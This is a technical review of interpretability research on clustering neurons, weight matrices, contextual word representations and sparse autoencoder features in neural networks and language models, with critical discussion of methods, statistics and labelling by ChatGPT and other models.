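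A low n-cut can also be spurious. With L2 regularisation, Filan and colleagues sometimes got values near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks until the value rose, so their L2 results are a selected sample. Nearly disconnected neurons may also explain the very low values for shuffled L1 networks. Results also depend on the number of clusters. In a separate test on pruned MLPs with 4, 7 or 10 clusters, the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles in 116 of 120 comparisons, but this happened in none of the 40 comparisons with two clusters.

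### Why clusters form

One possible reason for the clusters is that parts of a network compute different things in parallel. Filan and colleagues tested this with images of two digits side by side. In one dataset, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were random and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which is easier if it processes each half of the image separately. Unpruned MLPs trained on sums had a mean n-cut of 9.87, against 10.31 after shuffling. For the matching digits, the gap was much smaller, 10.04 against 10.10.

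But networks trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone. If separate clusters had handled digits and lines, their n-cuts should have been lower than both.

Clusters seem to form when a network learns, even if it learns only arbitrary labels, and not simply because it is trained. MLPs trained on 60,000 random images with random labels could not learn the labels, and their n-cut before pruning stayed at its untrained level. With 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles.

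Filan and colleagues also built clusters into networks before training. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6. Before training, about 46% of the hidden edge weight connected neurons with the same tag. After training and pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, with no loss of accuracy. The initial clusters were strongly connected but had no function, so a low n-cut cannot show that a cluster has a particular function.

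### Testing clusters against random groups

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) then tested the clusters for function in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They built one graph from the weights of each image classifier and another from its activations, with squared rank correlations between neurons as edges. They clustered each graph as a whole and layer by layer, giving four partitions per network. They then divided any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer.

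They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. Without this control, a large cluster would look important just because removing many neurons does more damage than removing a few. The groups could still differ in other ways. For example, removing a cluster of neurons with unusually large weights could do more damage than removing a random group, even if the neurons in the cluster had unrelated functions.

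To measure a group's importance, Hod and colleagues ablated it by setting its weights to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. They also computed the drop for each image class and subtracted the smallest from the largest, since removing a group that serves only one class should reduce accuracy on that class far more than on others. To measure input coherence, they optimised an image to activate the group's neurons as strongly as possible and recorded the total activation. A single image should activate all of them strongly only if they respond to compatible things. The score sums absolute values taken before the activation function, so a neuron that the image strongly suppresses also raises it. The distance $1-|r|$ in the worked example likewise treats strongly negatively correlated neurons as similar.

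For each measure, they report an effect size of $2x/(x+\mu)$, averaged over groups, where $x$ is the value for a cluster and $\mu$ the mean for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 means that the cluster scores 1.5 times as high as the random groups. The ranges here cover the four partitions:

| Network and data | Accuracy drop | Difference between classes | Activation by one image |
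|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.93–1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.87–1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.04–1.08 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.05–1.10 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | not tested |

The typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons. The average accuracy drop was clearly above the random level in only 5 of 20 conditions, four of them in VGG-16. But a second statistic, based on how each cluster ranks among its random groups, was significant in 19 of the 20. Both results could hold if the accuracy drop is unusually large for a minority of clusters and very small for many others. A researcher could therefore use the method to find clusters worth examining, but could not assume that any given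 cluster has a function.

The clusters did not specialise in image classes, averaging below random groups on the class measure in every condition. A fourth measure, how confidently the network classified the optimised image, also showed coherence in very few conditions. A cluster might instead detect something that many classes share, such as a texture. The activation scores are more consistent with this, although in the small CNNs they were no better than chance.

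Hod and colleagues were surprised to find no clear overall difference between clustering by weights and by activations. An exception was the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, where activation-based clusters scored 1.33 and 1.38 for activation by one image, while weight-based clusters scored 0.87 and 1.01. This test favours activation-based clusters to some extent, since neurons whose activations rise and fall together should be easier to activate with one image.

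Redundancy could also explain some of the results, because several near-copies of one neuron would form a coherent cluster without dividing up any work. Hod and colleagues reply that networks trained without dropout or L2 regularisation, which should contain fewer copies, did at least as well. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the effect sizes for the accuracy drop after ablation were 0.99 to 1.05 without regularisation and 0.68 to 0.96 with it. The figures reported for the optimised images in the unregularised networks are nearly identical to the ablation figures, which looks like a copying error, so only the ablation results support this reply.

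The clearest example of clusters having a function comes from MLPs trained to add two digits placed side by side in an image. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and they did so more than random groups of neurons. In this case, the researchers knew to look for a split between the two halves.

### Experts in language models

MoEfication, a method from 2022, divides the MLP neurons of a trained language model into groups called experts, so that the model can compute only the experts needed for a given input. It groups neurons either by their weights or by how often they are active together. According to *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024), a survey, this saves a lot of computation without harming overall performance. This result suggests that neurons needed for the same input are often in the same expert, but it does not show what any expert does.

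Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, used MoEfication only to group the neurons of T5, a language model without built-in experts, and left its parameters and computation unchanged. They compared T5 with Switch Transformer, whose designers had divided its neurons into experts before training. Both had 16 experts per layer.

They defined 576 binary tests. Of these, 529 tested which of two senses a word had in a sentence, 39 tested whether a factual statement was correct, and 8 came from standard language tasks. For each test, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the answer, then checked whether these neurons were concentrated in particular experts.

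In Switch Transformer, 35% of experts counted as functional for word senses, 26% for facts and 22% for tasks. When Zhang and colleagues divided the same trained neurons at random, the shares were 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The random share for word senses is surprisingly high, probably because some neurons do well on many of the 529 tests, so an expert that receives several of them by chance passes many tests. Random groups in an untrained network reached only 0.2%, so comparing trained experts with untrained ones would have greatly exaggerated the effect. The experts that MoEfication found in T5 also concentrated specialised neurons.

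Disturbing the activations of the 3% of experts chosen for a function reduced performance on that function almost to chance. Disturbing the same number of individually specialised neurons reduced it less. This is better evidence for groups than concentration alone, because it shows that neurons outside the top 1% also contribute. The functions of experts largely settled after about 15% of training, while those of single neurons took about 75%.

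Zhang and colleagues also found that some neurons were good at both facts and tasks, but each neuron can belong to only one expert. The names of the functions also came from the datasets, so an expert that specialised in something outside the 576 tests would have had no name.

### Communities of weight matrices

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) cluster whole weight matrices from Llama 2 models with about 7 billion parameters. Each layer has seven of these matrices, four for attention (which moves information between tokens) and three for the MLP. One MLP matrix contains weights for thousands of neurons, so the results give little information about how individual neurons group.

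The links between matrices came from 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 labelled up to 100 questions from each set with the skills they required, using a list of 53 skills. A pruning program removed the weights that mattered least for each set. A matrix was strongly linked to a set if many of its weights remained and the model's accuracy changed little. Combining each set's skills with its links to matrices gave every matrix a skill profile, and matrices with similar profiles were strongly linked to each other.

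Bhandari and colleagues found communities by running the Louvain algorithm, a predecessor of Leiden, 100 times. They counted how often each pair of matrices fell in the same community and applied hierarchical clustering to the counts. The linkage rule is listed as average in a figure caption but as Ward in the supplement, and the two can produce different trees.

They also grouped the skills by the matrices that they shared and compared these groups with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. For this they used the adjusted Rand index, which starts from the share of pairs on which two groupings agree, $RI$, and corrects it for chance:

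$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{RI-\mathbb{E}[RI]}{\max(RI)-\mathbb{E}[RI]}$$

Identical groupings score 1 and random agreement scores about 0. The skill groups scored between about −0.05 and 0.08 across three models and all pruning levels, so they matched the human categories no better than chance. The models may organise skills differently from people, but the skill labels may also be poor. For example, they include echoic memory, a brief memory for sounds, which written questions seem unlikely to require.

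The communities of matrices had significantly different mixes of skills, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because the method grouped the matrices by their skill profiles.

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) gave a more independent test. Bhandari and colleagues chose datasets that matched a community's skills and trained only the matrices in that community. As a control, they trained an equal number of other matrices. Training the community changed the weights more, but accuracy did not differ significantly from the control, and training all matrices worked best. They conclude that the models spread knowledge widely instead of storing each skill in one community. However, the control was demanding because it replaced each matrix with one of the same type only one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, this comparison could miss specialisation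 that extends over several layers.

### Material for a label

A labelling model given only a weight cluster would receive a list of neuron numbers and connection strengths. Hod and colleagues say that their method is not designed to identify a group's task. To label the group, the model also needs evidence from inputs or outputs, such as the images that most activate the group, an optimised image, or the classes on which accuracy falls after ablation. For language models, this evidence can be texts and predicted tokens. It can also be built into the graph before clustering. For example, a graph can link neurons to the tokens for which they matter, and then link neurons that share tokens. The Louvain algorithm can then find groups of neurons, and the tokens most strongly linked to each group can serve as evidence for its label.

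Clusters found in weights pose a further labelling problem because the weights connect neurons in different layers. A neuron that detects wheels may be in the same cluster as one that detects cars because the first feeds into the second, but the two need not be active on the same images. Many labelling pipelines average the neurons' activations, which could produce the label "cars" and leave out the wheels. Newer methods for language models tend to avoid this by grouping neurons that respond similarly to the same texts, and a labelling model can then use those texts to label the cluster.

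## A tree of BERT's word representations, labelled by ChatGPT

Clusters of words are easier to label than clusters of neurons, because a language model can read the words themselves. An early direct test of language-model labels used clusters of words in context. Each unit was one occurrence of a word in a sentence, represented by the vector of activations that a layer of the network outputs for it. "May" in "the election in May" and "may" in "it may rain" are two units with different vectors. In a table of these vectors, with one row per occurrence and one column per coordinate, this research groups the rows, while neuron clustering groups the columns.

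### The tree and its human labels

The method comes from Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They ran 250,000 random sentences from a 2018 news corpus through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and recorded the vector for every word at each of its 12 layers. To save memory, they dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words such as "the" and "of". This left about 210,000 vectors per layer. Starting with each word in its own cluster, they merged clusters using Ward linkage until 1,000 were left. The method therefore groups words rather than neurons, although the paper at one point describes it as clustering "hidden nodes".

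They chose 1,000 clusters by trial and error, to avoid very large clusters and clusters with fewer than five different words. They also tried the silhouette score, but it did not give reliable results.

Three annotators then examined 279 random clusters from the last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, with the sentences the words came from. If they found the cluster meaningful, they gave it a label. They also judged whether it would form a meaningful group with its sibling, the cluster that shares its parent in the tree. The labels are paths from general to specific, such as "semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey", and a cluster can have several.

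The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) meaningful. Of the 187 clusters shown with a sibling, they judged that 142 (76%) could be combined with it. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.61 on whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 on whether it could be combined with its sibling. But these figures measure each annotator's agreement with the final answer, which the annotators' answers helped determine, so agreement between annotators was probably lower.

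Some siblings make good sense. One cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages, and its sibling held decimals used for sums of money. A standard part-of-speech tagger would put both under "cardinal number". It is less clear how much of the 76% is due to the tree. Many unrelated clusters of names could also be combined under "proper nouns", so the figure needs to be compared with the figure for random pairs of clusters.

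A label can also fit a cluster overall but not every sentence in it. One cluster contained words for female roles, such as "Moms" and "Granny", together with "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contained "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues interpret this grouping as a bias that BERT learned from its training data.

### ChatGPT as the annotator

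In 2023, members of the same group replaced the annotators with ChatGPT. Their prompt gave it a list of words and asked for a short label that best described them. The prompt left out the sentences around the words, which the human annotators had seen. Using ChatGPT made labelling cheap enough for them to label 39,000 clusters from BERT and four similar models.

To check the labels, they showed three people the word clouds of BERT clusters, some sample sentences and ChatGPT's labels. The judges also compared these labels with the earlier human ones. This table counts the majority verdicts:

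| Question | Verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If it is acceptable, is it accurate? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.31 or 0.34 (the text and the table differ) |
| Which label is better? | 82 ChatGPT, 121 equal, 58 human, 8 without a majority | 0.56 |

About 91% of the labels were acceptable, but only 67% were both acceptable and accurate, and the judges often disagreed about accuracy. ChatGPT's label was at least as good as the human one in 75% of cases, and most of those were ties. When the judges had a preference, they chose ChatGPT's label in 82 cases and the human one in 58. If there were no difference in quality, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The format may also have influenced the judges, since ChatGPT wrote ordinary phrases and the human labels were strings of tags.

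Three clusters show how the labels could differ:

| Members of the cluster | Human label | ChatGPT's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey terms | Semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey | Terms related to ice hockey |
| Verbs in the third person singular, present tense | Verb: present: third person singular | Actions/Events in News Articles |
| Words about crime and assault | Semantic: crime: assault | None, because a content filter blocked the request |

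The content filter accounted for 10 of the 58 cases in which the human label won. In another 8, the words shared a form or a grammatical role, but ChatGPT looked for a shared meaning, as it did with the verbs. Overall, ChatGPT gave 86% of clusters a semantic label, compared with 68% for the human annotators. It gave only 1% a lexical label, such as one for hyphenated words or abbreviations, compared with 17% for the annotators. This preference for semantic labels is a serious fault in an interpretability tool, because it can make a network that sorts words by grammar appear to sort them by topic.

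Other labels were too imprecise, including those for a cluster of US rock bands and a cluster of cricket scores. The cricket cluster contained numbers such as 285, 105 and 481, which are recognisable as runs only from the surrounding sentences.

ChatGPT labelled most of the clusters that people had found uninterpretable. This may be a strength, as the researchers claim, but a language model can find a theme in almost any list of words. The judges also saw the label before they assessed it, which makes a vague theme easier to accept. Labels for random lists of words would help to show whether ChatGPT found real themes that people had missed.

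The test covered individual clusters from a single cut through the tree. ChatGPT did not label the larger branches, so the only evidence that those branches are meaningful is the annotators' answers about siblings.

### The cost of the tree

Bottom-up clustering with Ward linkage needs the distance between every pair of units. 200,000 vectors form 20 billion pairs, and storing their distances at eight bytes each takes 160 GB. Dalvi and colleagues put the actual memory use at about 400 GB. Doubling the number of vectors would quadruple the memory needed.

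Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared the tree with two alternatives, k-means and the Leaders algorithm. The Leaders algorithm goes through the data once and groups each point with an earlier one if the two are close enough. It then replaces each group with its centre and builds a tree from the centres.

They needed clusters with known correct answers, so they fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech. A cluster counts as aligned if at least 95% of its words have the same tag, and a tag counts as covered if at least one cluster is aligned with it. The overall score is the average of the two shares:

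$$\lambda=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{aligned clusters}}{\text{all clusters}}+\frac{\text{covered tags}}{\text{all tags}}\right)$$

These are the results for 600 clusters in the last layer, with memory and time averaged over the last three layers:

| Method | Words in context | Aligned clusters | Covered tags | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB | 13.8 hours |
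| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | not given | not given |
| Leaders, then tree | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB | 14.2 hours |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB | 9.0 hours |

K-means did at least as well as the tree on the same data, and it could process nearly four times as much data with a small fraction of the memory. It also beat the tree on syntactic and semantic tags.

However, the test may favour k-means. Fine-tuning pulls the vectors towards the categories of the task, which probably makes the clusters more compact. In BERT without fine-tuning, Dalvi and colleagues found clusters so irregular in shape that assigning new words to the nearest centre was inaccurate. The score also doesn't measure whether related clusters are near each other, which is the main thing a tree adds. A small cluster is also enough to cover a tag, even if most words with that tag are elsewhere.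 Hawasly and colleagues warn that the score may miss important aspects of quality.

They also argue that more data improves the clusters. When they halved the data by removing words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, coverage in one layer of Llama 2 fell from 56% to 29%. But the drop may be due more to which words they removed than to the amount of data. Determiners and prepositions are among the most frequent words in English, so some tags may have lost nearly all their examples.

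### Later comparisons and prompts

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the same kind of tree to explain single predictions by finding the cluster that an important word belongs to. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, tested whether such clusters matter to the prediction. They took the average vector of the relevant cluster, removed that direction from the model's representation, and measured the change in the model's confidence. On Llama 2, the changes for three text-classification datasets were 0.026, 0.041 and 0.080 with the tree's clusters, and 0.010, 0.023 and 0.050 with k-means. On RoBERTa and Qwen2.5, the two methods were within 0.015 of each other. So on some models, k-means may find clusters that matter less to the prediction, a difference that a test based on grammatical tags would not necessarily detect.

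Yu, Garg and colleagues propose a method that learns a fixed set of vectors, called a codebook, and assigns each word to the nearest one. It gives only flat clusters, but it had the largest effect of the three methods on Llama 2 and used 2.5 GB for 500,000 words, compared with 17.5 GB for k-means. The tree needed 229 GB for 200,000 words and failed beyond that.

Evidence from speech also favours bottom-up methods. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) clusters segments of recorded speech to find repeated words, and bottom-up methods recovered the vocabulary better than K-means in three languages. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, although some words are far more common than others. This matters less for the BERT tree, because Dalvi and colleagues had already removed every word with more than ten occurrences.

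Researchers still adjust the data and the number of clusters by hand. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) cuts its tree into 400 clusters and uses at most 20 occurrences of each word. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), which has Gemini 2.0 Flash label clusters of code tokens, leaves out very frequent tokens such as "int" and semicolons. It also discards clusters with more than 15,000 tokens as uninformative. These exclusions make the remaining clusters easier to label, but the labels describe only part of what the model represents.

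Running k-means first and then grouping the resulting clusters can produce a hierarchy with little computation. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) divides 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters this way, then combines those into 12 larger groups. Its labelling prompt also addresses two weaknesses of the 2023 prompt. It includes the context around each piece of text, and it presents all the clusters together with an instruction to choose names that distinguish them. The prompt in *Beyond Linear Concepts* treats the predicted next tokens as a secondary signal for early layers, but instructs the labelling model to weight them heavily for late ones.

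### From words to neurons

The memory needed to build the tree depends on the number of units being clustered, whether they are word representations or neurons. A layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, and the distances between all pairs of them take up only about 0.16 GB. For all 307,200 neurons in the model, the distances would take up nearly 380 GB. A separate tree for each layer therefore needs little memory, but a single tree for the whole network runs into the same limit as the BERT tree.

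ChatGPT's 67% accuracy in labelling word clusters is not an estimate of label accuracy for neuron clusters. The labelling model can process every member of a word cluster, but its only information about neurons is the texts that activate them, and those texts may represent only some of the cluster. Arora and colleagues compared human and model labels for neuron clusters separately. The preference for topics over grammar is more likely to apply to neuron clusters too. If a group of neurons fires on a verb ending in news articles, the labelling model could easily label the group as responding to news.

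A word cluster with several labels also differs from a neuron with several functions. In an example from Dalvi and colleagues, every word in the cluster is the first name of a German footballer and starts a sentence, so all the labels apply to each word at once. A polysemantic neuron may respond to months in one text and brackets in another, even if no single text contains both.

Labelled word clusters can also help to find neurons. The 2023 study scores each coordinate $n$ of the word vectors by its average value on the words in a cluster $C$, minus its average on a random set of words $\hat C$:

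$$R(n,C)=\mu_n(C)-\mu_n(\hat C)$$

A high score links the coordinate to a concept that already has a label. With a different method, Dalvi and colleagues found that 19 coordinates were enough to identify Muslim names, while names of people in general required 74. They call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates are part of the output of BERT's layers, not the hidden layer of an MLP. The scoring method would also work for MLP neurons, but it can only link them to concepts that already have a word cluster.

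## Density-based trees of sparse autoencoder features

Most clusters in the BERT tree were easy to name, but nobody labelled its larger branches, so it is unclear whether concepts become more general towards the root. In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, a group called Team Steer asked whether the features of sparse autoencoders form a hierarchy, with general concepts at the root and specific ones at the leaves.

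The clustered units were decoder directions. The decoder is the half of an autoencoder that turns features back into activations, and a feature's decoder direction is the vector it adds when it fires. Two features with similar directions change the activations in similar ways, even if they never fire on the same word. Clustering these directions requires only the autoencoder's weights, not text.

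### How HDBSCAN builds its tree

HDBSCAN is built on single linkage, the rule that let one polysemantic neuron join months to brackets in the worked example. To make such bridges less likely, it first changes the distances. The core distance of a unit, $\mathrm{core}_k(x)$, is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, so it is small where units are dense. The mutual reachability distance between two units is

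$$d_k(x,y)=\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(x),\ \mathrm{core}_k(y),\ d(x,y)\}$$

Units in dense regions keep roughly their original distances, while an isolated unit moves away from everything else.

The algorithm then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all units. Removing these links from longest to shortest splits the units into smaller and smaller groups, which gives the same dendrogram as single linkage on the new distances.

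This dendrogram has too many branches to read, so HDBSCAN condenses it. Starting from the root, it checks the size of both groups at every split. If one group is below the minimum cluster size, its units are treated as dropping out of the cluster, and the larger group continues as the same cluster. A split creates new branches only if both groups are large enough.

To get a flat set of clusters, the algorithm works upwards from the leaves, compares each cluster's stability with the total for its children, and keeps whichever is higher. Units outside all the selected clusters are noise, which the hdbscan library labels −1.

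Suppose ten month neurons are 0.1 apart, ten bracket neurons are 0.1 apart, and the two groups are 1 apart. One mixed neuron is 1/3 from all twenty. With $k=3$ and a minimum size of 3, the mutual reachability distances equal the original ones, so the mixed neuron still links the groups, and single linkage with a cut at 0.5 would merge everything. But HDBSCAN scores clusters by how long they last as the density $\lambda$ (one divided by distance) rises. The months and brackets separate at $\lambda=3$ and each group lasts until $\lambda=10$, so each has a stability of $10\times(10-3)=70$. The cluster of all 21 neurons has a stability of at most $21\times3=63$, below the two groups' combined 140, so HDBSCAN returns the months and brackets as separate clusters.

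The mixed neuron is left on its own and becomes noise. If it were slightly closer to the months, it would fall out of the month cluster just after the split, and the library would still count it as a weak member of that cluster. Neither result shows that the neuron belongs to both groups.

The noise label means that a unit has no dense group around it. The unit may still be easy to interpret, as a feature for one rare word could be. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, consider it an advantage that the algorithm can leave units unclustered, because a method that must assign every unit to a cluster will return poor clusters if there are no clear ones.

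### Families of decoder directions

Team Steer clustered autoencoder features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity between decoder directions. They list a minimum cluster size of 3, a minimum sample size of 3 (the $k$ of the core distance) and an ε of 0.3. The ε is presumably the threshold that *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (Malzer and Baum, 2019) introduced to prevent splits below a chosen distance. Without it, a small minimum cluster size can produce many tiny clusters in dense regions.

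Most features were noise. In Gemma 2 2B, more than 90% of features were noise in every layer. In GPT-2 Small, only about 35% of features were in a cluster even in the best layer. The post doesn't give the total number of clusters, but one cluster in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small is numbered 1,296, so that layer probably has about 1,300 or more. With roughly 24,500 features and at most 35% of them in clusters, the average cluster would have fewer than seven members.

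GPT-4o mini labelled individual features from their strongest activations, and also wrote summaries for whole clusters. These are four of the clusters in GPT-2 Small:

| Layer | Features | Common theme | Labels of the individual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Compass directions | Four of them are nearly identical labels for "north" |
| 5 | 5 | The word "side" in several senses | One is about dominance in a competition |
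| 5 | 8 | Days of the week, and "yesterday" | Not given |
| 8 | 11 | Cooking | Five do not mention food |

The cooking cluster is the most puzzling. Two of its features have labels about punctuation or special characters, one about numbers, one about spatial relationships and one about improving a setting. Team Steer believe the cluster label reveals what the individual labels missed. This is plausible, since a feature for commas in recipes could easily get the label "punctuation". But a cluster label can also leave out features that don't fit. Testing the label "cooking" on texts that activate the two punctuation features would help settle this, but the post gives examples instead of scores.

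The post also doesn't answer its question about a hierarchy, because it examines only the selected clusters, not the branches above or below them. The compass cluster would have been a good place to look, because it has four features for north, four for south, three for east and five for west, enough for each direction to form its own branch. The ε threshold affects only which clusters are selected, so any such branches would still be in the tree. Team Steer conclude only that decoder weights by themselves can reveal some families of features. They also tried k-means and bottom-up clustering, with mixed results.

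Even a fully labelled tree of this kind might not be the hierarchy they were looking for. Its inner nodes are sets of features, and its levels reflect density. If the autoencoder had a general feature for compass directions, that feature would be a leaf next to "north" and "south", not their parent.

### Lobes of features that fire together

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped features by when they fire, then checked whether the groups also had similar decoder directions. It used about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 50,000 documents. Two features counted as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens, even on different words.

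They compared five measures of co-occurrence. The one that best matched the decoder directions was the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi=\frac{p_{AB}-p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the fractions of blocks in which features A and B fire, and $p_{AB}$ is the fraction in which both fire. If each feature fires in 100 of 1,000 blocks and both fire in 50, $\phi$ is $(0.05-0.01)/0.09=0.44$.

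Li and colleagues used spectral clustering on these values to group the features into what they call lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two clusters, one lobe was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe mostly split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The researchers named the lobes using document types rather than a language model. For each type, they counted how often each lobe had a larger share of its features active than any other lobe. A name like "scientific papers" therefore describes the documents in which a lobe is most active, not what its features represent.

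To test the link with decoder directions, Li and colleagues also clustered the features by cosine similarity and measured how much information the two sets of clusters shared. This was 954 standard deviations above chance, as estimated by shuffling the labels. Separately, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

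These figures make coincidence extremely unlikely, but they do not measure how closely the lobes match the directions. With 16,000 features, even a modest match can be many standard deviations above chance. The result supports clustering decoder directions to find related features. It is weaker evidence for a hierarchy, because Li and colleagues ran the clustering separately for two and three lobes, so the smaller lobes did not have to fit inside the larger ones.

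### Feature splitting and absorption

Autoencoder features also depend on the size of the dictionary, the number of features the autoencoder can learn. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder has several narrower features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate features for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless because both features are easy to recognise.

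In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing in some cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fired on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part.

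Absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose that "starts with S" has direction $u$ and "short" has direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation vector for "short" is $u+v$. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with direction $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ can reproduce this vector with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. A common training penalty is proportional to the total activation, so the single feature incurs a smaller penalty, and the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on "short".

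Absorption also changes the distances that HDBSCAN uses. The features for "short" and "starts with S" would be at cosine distance 1 if they stayed separate, but absorption reduces this to $1-1/\sqrt2=0.293$. If the feature for another S word absorbed the same direction, its distance from "short" would fall from 1 to 0.5. The autoencoder would then have a family of S words largely because of its sparsity penalty. The effect can be much smaller in practice. The real "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction estimated by a linear classifier.

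Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) showed how it develops by training autoencoders of different sizes on a small language model of children's stories. In the autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "Lily" and "Sue". In the autoencoder with 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 3 could group these three features into a family only in the larger autoencoder, although the language model was the same. A tree of features therefore partly reflects choices made in training the autoencoder.

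### Autoencoders trained to be hierarchical

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general features intact by training nested dictionaries. In their largest autoencoder, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors for all the dictionary sizes $m$:

$$\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat x_{1:m}\rVert^2$$

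Here $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. Since the early features cannot rely on later ones, they tend to stay general.

On the first-letter task, with an average of 40 active features per token, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard autoencoder. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. On artificial data with a known tree, the nested autoencoder recovered the parent and child features, while the standard one showed absorption.

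The decoder directions of the nested autoencoder were also less similar to each other. HDBSCAN might therefore find fewer families among them, even though the nested autoencoder preserves general concepts better. Running HDBSCAN on these directions would be a good test of whether the clusters in decoder directions come from absorption.

Nested training puts features in a rough order from general to specific, but it does not link parents to children. It also does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Other designs build in the links. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), each general feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the general feature is active. This design forces a corgi feature under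 a dog feature to fire only when the dog feature does, so that pattern is not evidence of a hierarchy in the language model.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this firing pattern is a poor test even in autoencoders that do not enforce it. Earlier researchers had treated one feature as the parent of another if it was active nearly every time the other fired. By this rule, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature happened to be weakly active on the party words. Another feature, which had no clear meaning and fired on 20% of all tokens, counted as the parent of many others.

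Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that the decoder directions of both parent and child must point towards the child's concept. They estimated the concept's direction with a linear classifier trained to detect when the child fires. Their autoencoder learns an explicit tree, and its training encourages parent-child pairs to meet both conditions. On GPT-2 Small, more of its pairs met both than did pairs from standard autoencoders, nested autoencoders, or the autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which selects features with an algorithm called matching pursuit. Features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases.

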